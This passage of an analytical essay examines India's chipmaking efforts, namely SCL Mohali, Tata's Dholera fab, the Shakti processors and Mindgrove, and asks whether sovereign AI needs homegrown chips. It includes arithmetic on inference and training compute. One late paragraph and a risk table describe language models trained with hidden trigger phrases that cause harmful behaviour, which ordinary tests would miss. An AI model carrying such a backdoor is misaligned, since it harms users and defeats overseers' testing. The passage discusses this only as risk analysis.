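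"Indigenous" is therefore a matter of degree. Kamakoti seems to accept this, since he told Outlook Business that components should have "maximal indigenisation", which is less than total.

### SCL and the Tata fab

SCL is getting a large upgrade but will apparently stay at 180 nm. Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) describes a plan to replace outdated equipment on the 180 nm line and raise its capacity from 700 to 1,500 wafers a month. Das's *Tata, Cyient, Applied Materials win mandate to modernize chip fab* (2025) reports that the three parts of the project went to Cyient Semiconductors, to a Tata company and to a subsidiary of Applied Materials in December 2025. By then the cost had risen to 45 billion rupees, about 500 million dollars.

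Cyient is to supply three specialised processes, for radio circuits, high-voltage power control and image sensors, according to Machinist's *Cyient Semiconductors qualifies for SCL Mohali revamp bid* (2025). These will let SCL make more kinds of chip, but they are not the move to 90 or 45 nm that Kamakoti wanted.

The extra capacity would help with his million chips. If each one measured 5 mm by 5 mm, an eight-inch wafer would hold about 1,170, so a million would need over 850 wafers even if every chip worked. That is more than SCL's present line can start in a month.

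Modernisation of the Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali has been slow. In *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory (SCL)*, Manish Tewari, the member of parliament for Chandigarh, complained of "repeated delays". The 2026–27 budget set aside 9 billion rupees, a fifth of the planned 45 billion, according to Projects Today's *Centre earmarks Rs 900-cr for Mohali's Semiconductor Laboratory modernisation* (2026). The government has also promised not to privatise SCL, so it can keep serving customers that a commercial fab might turn away, according to Digital India's *Government of India to invest ₹4,500 crore for modernization of SCL Mohali*.

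The Tata fab at Dholera, in Gujarat, is a much bigger project, with a planned investment of $10.7 billion. Kamakoti welcomed it as a 28 nm fab, but it will start with older technology. TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that early production will rely mainly on 90 nm. Tata Electronics says it always planned to begin with 55 and 90 nm and add 28 nm later. That seems to conflict with the Tata Group's annual report, in which its chairman called 28 nm the starting point, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics to start India's first chip fab with 90nm technology*.

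Commercial production at Tata's Dholera plant has slipped from the end of 2026 to the middle of 2028. The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is keeping a nail free on his office wall for the first wafer, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Tata has since announced more partnerships to speed up the work, according to WebIndia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab as India's semicon* (2026).

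The fab's process technology will come from Powerchip (PSMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker. The fab will make India less dependent on foreign factories, but it will still need foreign companies for spare parts, servicing and new processes. This dependence is weaker, because a supplier that falls out with India can't easily take back a machine that is already running.

Packaging is further along than fabrication. In July 2026 the prime minister opened CG Semi's plant in Gujarat, which can package 200 million chips a year. The plant packages chips but doesn't print their circuits, though many reports, including Stan (2026), *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, call this chip production.

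### Looking for customers

The Shakti group aimed for a commercially viable ecosystem by 2020. Kamakoti told Hebbar that without one, the project would "live and die in some academic paper". A survey had found 493 Indian companies that might use Shakti, and by early 2019 the group had met about 20 of them.

In August 2020, MeitY launched the Swadeshi ("of one's own country") Microprocessor Challenge to attract more users. Students and start-ups competed to build products around Shakti or C-DAC's Vega processors. Industrial Automation India's *Finalists announced under Swadeshi Microprocessor Challenge* gives 6,169 teams, and a news report on the IIT Madras website gives 6,170, including more than 500 start-ups. The Digitimes Asia article that IIT Madras republished gives only around 500 teams. That may be a mix-up with the number of start-ups, since all three sources give more than 10,000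 participants.

These numbers show interest in the processors but are weak evidence of adoption, because the first stage required only a quiz, an abstract and a proposal. Thirty teams reached the final and ten won. The first prize was 35 lakh rupees, according to Business Today's *MeitY felicitates winners of microprocessor challenge* (2021), or about 46,000 dollars. That would help pay for a prototype but is far too little to bring a chip to market.

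Kamakoti told Analytics India Magazine about five companies from his lab: InCore, Mindgrove, Chakra Electronics, Vyoma Systems and SecurWeave. All five were building on the Shakti core, and he was mentoring them.

Mindgrove, founded in 2021, has the best-documented product. Its Secure IoT chip, also called the S2401, is meant for devices such as smart meters. It has a C-class core and runs at up to 700 MHz, twice the clock speed of Risecreek. *India's First Commercial-Grade High-Performance Microcontroller* (Raj, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the chip ran the video game Doom smoothly.

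Its price is another answer to the cost objection. Mindgrove estimated at the launch in May 2024 that the chip would cost 30% less than similar ones, according to Design & Reuse's *Fabless semiconductor startup Mindgrove launches India's first indigenously designed commercial high-performance MCU* (2024). In *Mindgrove Debuts RISC-V Prototype MCU*, Jain explains that the company aims to offer 60–70% of the features of high-end chips for 30–40% less. Kamakoti hoped to match import prices through volume, whereas Mindgrove hopes to beat them by leaving out features its customers don't need.

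Jain expected production to begin in the last quarter of 2024, but *Mindgrove to begin commercial production of its Secure IoT chip* (Singh, 2026) reported that it was still about to begin in May 2026, when Raj's readers could only join a waiting list for evaluation boards. None of these accounts gives the number of chips sold. Strategic users have also been slow to adopt SHAKTI. Electronics For You's *SHAKTI Microprocessor* reported that adoption in defence, nuclear power and government was "yet to be seen on a massive scale".

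The group missed its 2020 goal by a wide margin, though it had produced working chips and a handful of companies. When Kamakoti spoke to Digitimes Asia years after the deadline, he was still waiting for the start-ups to deliver their first chip, which he expected to be a commercial proof of concept.

Mindgrove's Secure IoT chip will be less Indian than IRIS. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes it at 28 nm because India had no suitable fab, even for the prototypes, according to The Mainstream's *Mindgrove Technologies plans to launch India's first indigenously designed commercial microcontroller*. Mindgrove is therefore the kind of small customer that Kamakoti fears a foreign fab will serve last. It could move production to Dholera once Tata offers 28 nm there, but it would have to redo the chip's physical layout for Powerchip's process and pay for a new set of masks.

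## From homegrown processors to sovereign AI

None of the existing Shakti chips could run a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, at a useful speed. The group designed them for other jobs, and Kamakoti's security argument is about processors in general. But the government now presents Shakti as part of the foundation for Indian AI, and Kamakoti has occasionally linked the chips to AI himself.

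### What Kamakoti has said about AI hardware

His most direct remarks are in the 2019 interview with Hebbar. He said that intelligence, along with fault tolerance and security, set Shakti apart from similar projects. His group was working on intelligence both "at the edge" and "at the server". Edge devices, such as cameras and phones, process data themselves instead of sending it to a data centre. He also mentioned research at IIT Madras on brain-inspired computing, for which the institute had asked MeitY for more money.

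*Accelerating India's Economic Transformation*, Kamakoti's (2018) slides for a talk in Shimla, listed "embedded deep learning" as a challenge because phones and wearables often cannot upload their data. The connection may be poor or slow, and uploading uses energy and exposes private information. By 2022 the Shakti group was developing an accelerator, a circuit built for the arithmetic that AI models use, mainly to run models on such edge devices.

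The Shimla talk was about the AI Task Force he headed. Its main proposal was a National AI Mission with 12 billion rupees over five years. The slides also recommend data exchanges, technical standards and retraining for workers, but no chip programme. A long summary of the task force's report by the Centre for Internet & Society doesn't mention one either. The omission is a little surprising, since the chairman's own group was about to receive its first processor from Intel.

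He comes closest to linking homegrown chips with homegrown AI in Analytics India Magazine, which paraphrases him as saying that India needs hardware that supports building AI models within the country. According to the magazine, this need led him to take charge of Shakti. That is doubtful, because in his other interviews he gives security, supply and the needs of Indian industry as the reasons for the project, and the processors are poorly suited to building models. The reporter may have combined two separate remarks.

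There seems to be no published statement by Kamakoti that a country must have homegrown chips before it can have its own AI. He gives many speeches, so he may have said it somewhere. The claim would also follow fairly naturally from his views on defence systems, if those systems used AI. But when he has spoken about AI in recent years, he has mostly praised ways of doing it with less hardware.

### Why Shakti is not an AI chip

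A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters. It writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, the computer multiplies nearly every parameter by another number and adds up the results. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore needs about 7 billion multiply-adds per token.

Suppose a core runs at 100 MHz and completes one multiply-add per clock cycle. It does 100 million of them a second, so each token takes 70 seconds. This assumption overstates the speed of Shakti's C-class core, which can need up to eight cycles for a single multiplication. Even at one multiply-add per cycle, Mindgrove's 700 MHz chip would take ten seconds per token.

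The Shakti group was developing an accelerator that is a systolic array, a grid of small units that each do one multiply-add per cycle. In a common version, each unit holds one parameter, while inputs move left to right and partial sums move down. Each unit passes its results straight to its neighbours, so the chip rarely has to fetch them from memory. A 16-by-16 array does 256 multiply-adds per cycle, which would bring the time per token down to about 0.27 seconds.

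That figure doesn't include the time spent reading memory, which is often the limit. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip has to read 7 GB for every token. A memory that delivers four bytes per cycle at 100 MHz would need 17.5 seconds for that, and the array would be idle most of the time.

| Hardware at 100 MHz | Time per token | Time for a 130-token answer (about 100 words) |
|---|---|---|
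| One multiply-add per cycle | 70 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 16-by-16 array, ignoring memory | 0.27 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 16-by-16 array, four bytes of memory per cycle | 17.5 seconds | 38 minutes |

This is why makers of AI chips spend so much on fast memory and place it as close as they can to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Serving many users at once also helps, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them.

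Small chips are good enough for small models. A simple image classifier might need 50 million multiply-adds per picture, which the 100 MHz core could do in half a second. An accelerator needs an ordinary processor to load programs and move data, and Shakti could also do that job.

Engineers who attached an accelerator to Shakti would still have to write software that uses it. Kamakoti told Hebbar that any hardware his group adds "remains a waste" if the compiler doesn't use it. This problem is especially bad for AI chips because developers have written so much of their code for CUDA, the programming platform of the American chip company Nvidia. Konark Bhandari, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, writes in *Build, Not Buy* (2026) that many AI hardware start-ups have struggled because developers did not want to rewrite their software for a new design.

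### Training a model and running it

The calculation above is for inference, or running a finished model. Training is much harder. The computer has the model predict each token in a huge collection of text, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts every parameter slightly. This takes roughly three multiply-adds per parameter for each token.

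Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 4.2 × 10²² multiply-adds, which would take the 16-by-16 array around 52,000 years. Ten thousand arrays could finish in about five years, but only if they could exchange results quickly enough, so a training system needs very fast connections between its chips. Training also needs several times as much memory as inference, to store the adjustments as well as the parameters.

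Inference can happen on a device in the field. *An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India* gives the example of a self-driving car, which learns from millions of images during training but has no time to contact the cloud when something appears on the road. Indian companies have a better chance with chips for this kind of work. CNA's *India was late to the AI chip race* (2026) describes start-ups designing specialised AI chips for cameras and cars. Analytics India Magazine's phrase "building AI models" would normally mean training, the AI job that Shakti is least able to do.

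### Plans for larger chips

IIT Madras is designing a much faster 7 nm Shakti processor, which the electronics minister announced in October 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *Powering Next-Generation Technology* (2025) says it is for servers in finance, communications and defence, and calls it the backbone for technologies including AI. The factsheet gives no delivery date, but The Innovator reports the chip should be ready by 2028.

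A server processor runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators, which do nearly all the arithmetic for a large model. Calling the new chip a "backbone" is therefore an exaggeration if it means that the chip will do most of the AI work. It could replace an Intel or AMD processor in an AI server, but that would leave the Nvidia accelerators in place. A foreign fab will have to make the chip, because the Tata fab has no plans for processes more advanced than 28 nm.

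The government also wants an Indian graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI developers use for training. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said in an interview on 4 November 2026 that India should have "a GPU chip of our own" and that this would take about 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. He acknowledged that the project would be complex, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026).

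Two years may be enough to build a working prototype, but it is very little time to develop a chip that can compete with Nvidia's, along with the memory, connections and software it would need. "GPU" is also a broad term, so India could meet the target with a chip that is no use for training AI models. In September 2026, researchers at IIT Delhi announced what they called India's first working indigenous micro-GPU. It draws graphics for embedded displays such as industrial control panels, and so far it runs on an FPGA, according to Rediff's *IIT Delhi Researchers Design India's First Indigenous Micro-GPU, Reducing Import Dependence* (2026). The team plans a version with 8 to 16 cores and a move to a 65 nm chip.

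Manufacturing will be a problem for any serious Indian GPU. Rakesh Kumar, a professor in the United States who has written a book on chips, said in Business Today's *China is both a model and a warning for India's chip ambitions* (2026) that advanced chipmaking is "particularly hard" for India to enter, at least in the medium term.

SandLogic, a company in Bengaluru, has come closest to turning Shakti into an AI chip. It entered the Swadeshi Microprocessor Challenge in 2020 and added AI functions to Shakti to make an accelerator that recognises and classifies objects. It has since begun designing its own chip, but had not sent the design for manufacture by July 2026, according to *More for less* (2026), an article in IIT Madras' science magazine, *Shaastra*. Most of its customers use only its software. One carmaker has asked it for a voice assistant that runs inside the car, a task that suits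 a small chip much better than training AI models does.

An Indian GPU would also need buyers, and an opinion piece in Rising Kashmir argues that the government is making them harder to find by subsidising computing on Nvidia chips. The subsidy covers the full cost of training some large models and 40% of the cost of inference, with no end date and no commitment to buy Indian hardware later. The criticism is partly unfair, since there is no Indian GPU to buy and developers need computing now. But the government could promise to buy a certain number of Indian chips if they meet a stated standard. It would pay nothing until the chips were delivered, and designers would get the large order that Shakti never had.

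### Doing AI with less hardware

India could instead reduce its need for powerful chips. In November 2026 Kamakoti released *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from the institute's data science school and CeRAI. It proposes that India rely less on very large models and build smaller, specialised, multilingual ones that give the most public value for the least computing, energy and money. Deccan Chronicle attributes the proposal to researchers at the two centres. Kamakoti released it as director, which suggests that he approves of it but does not mean he wrote it.

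Kamakoti has been more explicit about Kompact AI, a system for running models on ordinary processors (CPUs) without GPUs. It belongs to Ziroh Labs, a California start-up that launched it at IIT Madras in April 2025 and is setting up a research centre with the institute. Kamakoti did not develop this system either. In the announcement by IIT Madras (2025), he called it a major step towards preventing a divide between those who can afford the largest computer systems and those who cannot. He added that attempts to learn "everything under the universe" were unsustainable and "bound to fail". AI has not developed that way so far, as the most capable models in 2026 are general-purpose.

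The announcement claims that Kompact AI delivers at least three times the performance of existing CPU methods with no loss of quality, and that developers can also train models with it. It says that IIT Madras helped to benchmark the 17 models available at launch, but gives no scores and doesn't name the processors. Hrishikesh Dewan, a co-founder of Ziroh Labs, made more modest claims when he spoke to Shaastra in 2026. He said that GPUs were necessary for training and for services with more than 10,000 users, and recommended Kompact AI for models of up to 32 billion parameters and fewer than 100 simultaneous users.

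Dewan's version is believable. A server processor that reads 300 GB a second from memory could go through 32 billion one-byte parameters about nine times a second, which gives one user about nine tokens a second before any optimisation. That might be enough for an office or a district hospital.

Frugal AI makes a country less dependent on GPUs, but the CPUs in Indian data centres are mostly foreign too. So were models that Ziroh Labs advertised at the launch, including America's Llama and China's DeepSeek and Qwen. However, a CPU is easier to replace than a GPU. If the 7 nm Shakti processor arrives and has fast enough memory, it could run modest models on its own, without India having to match Nvidia first.

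### Does sovereign AI need homegrown chips?

Parag Naik, the founder of Sampige Semiconductors, said that "India needs to own its AI stack from silicon to model" when his company agreed to develop AI chips with BharatGen, a government-funded project from IIT Bombay (New Kerala, *BharatGen, Sampige Semiconductors Partner to Build India's Sovereign AI Hardware*). The "stack" means everything that an AI service depends on, from chips to applications. Naik has an obvious interest in this view. BharatGen's founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, said in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that India must control the data, the architecture, the training process and the values that developers build into the model, but he did not mention chips.

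Bhandari gives a better argument for building hardware. He writes that India's AI strategy assumes the country will always be able to buy computing power and use foreign models, and that American policy has made both uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many AI chips most countries could import. The limits have since been withdrawn, but a later government could bring them back. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at hacking, to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. The US government later ordered the company to suspend foreigners' access to another model, Fable 5.

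These cases call for different remedies. An Indian GPU would not have restored access to Fable 5, because Anthropic controls that model. India would have needed a comparable model that it could run itself. A limit on chip imports is closer to Kamakoti's worry about supply, but it would not switch off the chips already in India. The government had assembled about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, against an original target of 10,000. Those would keep working for years, though India could not easily add to or replace them.

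Bhandari suggests that India specialise in advanced packaging, which places memory and processors very close together. He does not propose an Indian GPU. He focuses on interposers, the parts that connect the chips inside a package, which manufacturers can produce at 65 nm. He says that India can "easily" build the infrastructure, which seems optimistic given the delays at Dholera. His model is ASML, which became the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines while depending on the German company Zeiss for lenses and on thousands of other suppliers. He wants other countries to need something from India, which is close to Kamakoti's idea of sovereignty as having things to negotiate with.

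Maya Sherman, an AI policy researcher and former Israeli innovation attaché in India, defines sovereign AI more strictly, as running the whole stack without depending on others. But she told Shaastra (*No country is fully sovereign in AI*, 2026) that no country has achieved this and that in practice countries manage their dependencies. She expects them to form blocs whose members specialise in different parts of an AI system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also finds that almost every country has dependencies, and that American and Chinese companies supply most of the components.

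India is already managing its dependence in this way. It uses many Nvidia GPUs but is exploring accelerators from Google, AMD and others, according to The Innovator. Bhashini, the government's language-translation project, has moved 200 TiB of data and models from foreign cloud companies to the Indian company Yotta. Yotta's service is called Shakti Cloud, but it runs on Nvidia GPUs, not Shakti processors. The move required no Indian chips, but it gave an Indian company control of the hosting and, according to Yotta's chief executive, cut costs by 20–30%.

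Having several foreign suppliers protects a buyer if one of them raises prices or goes out of business. It helps less if they all answer to the same government, and Google, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Sherman herself says that sovereignty matters less in peacetime and that countries turn inward during wars. A homegrown chip offers some protection if that happens, but if it has to be made in a Taiwanese fab, India might not be able to get it when it needs it most.

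So for most purposes, sovereign AI doesn't require homegrown chips. A country can keep its data at home, train its own models and run them for years on imported chips. It needs homegrown chips, and fabs to make them, if it wants to keep expanding its AI during a long embargo, or if it won't accept chips it can't inspect in its most sensitive systems.

### Which AI risks a trusted chip would reduce

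Kamakoti's black-box argument applies to accelerators at least as well as to ordinary processors. A GPU holds the model's parameters and the users' data while it works, so a backdoor there could leak either. Replacing only the main processor with Shakti would leave that risk in place, and many other AI risks have little to do with the chip.

| Risk | Would a trusted homegrown chip help? |
|---|---|
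| Hidden hardware leaks data or shuts the system down | Yes, if the accelerator is trusted too |
| A foreign government blocks chip sales | Yes, if the chip is good enough and India can make it |
| A foreign company or government cuts off a model | No, India would need its own model or a downloaded one |
| Someone alters a model after its owner has approved it | Partly, if the chip checks the file before running it |
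| The model gives false or biased answers | No |
| The model has a hidden trigger or pursues an unintended goal | No |

Even a chip that works perfectly will not correct flaws in the AI model it runs. Manu Chopra, a co-founder of the Indian data company Karya, told Shaastra that a model may translate "The doctor is coming" in a way that assumes the doctor is a man. The model learned this assumption from its training text and would make the same mistake on any processor.

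Hidden triggers in models are a closer parallel to Kamakoti's argument. Researchers have trained language models that behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then do something harmful. Ordinary tests would probably miss the phrase, just as they would miss a secret 64-bit value in a processor. Openness also helps less with models than with chips. An engineer can read Shakti's source code and see what each part is for, but someone who downloads an open model's parameters may still be unable to tell what it will do in a new situation.

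Kamakoti has been much more trusting of models than of chips. He told Analytics India Magazine that language models are "like faithful kids" who will do exactly what you want if you give them relevant data. He was more cautious in his 2018 slides, where he asked for AI with explainable behaviour and a "rigorous audit" of how it was built. An Indian model on an Indian chip would need that audit as much as an imported model would.
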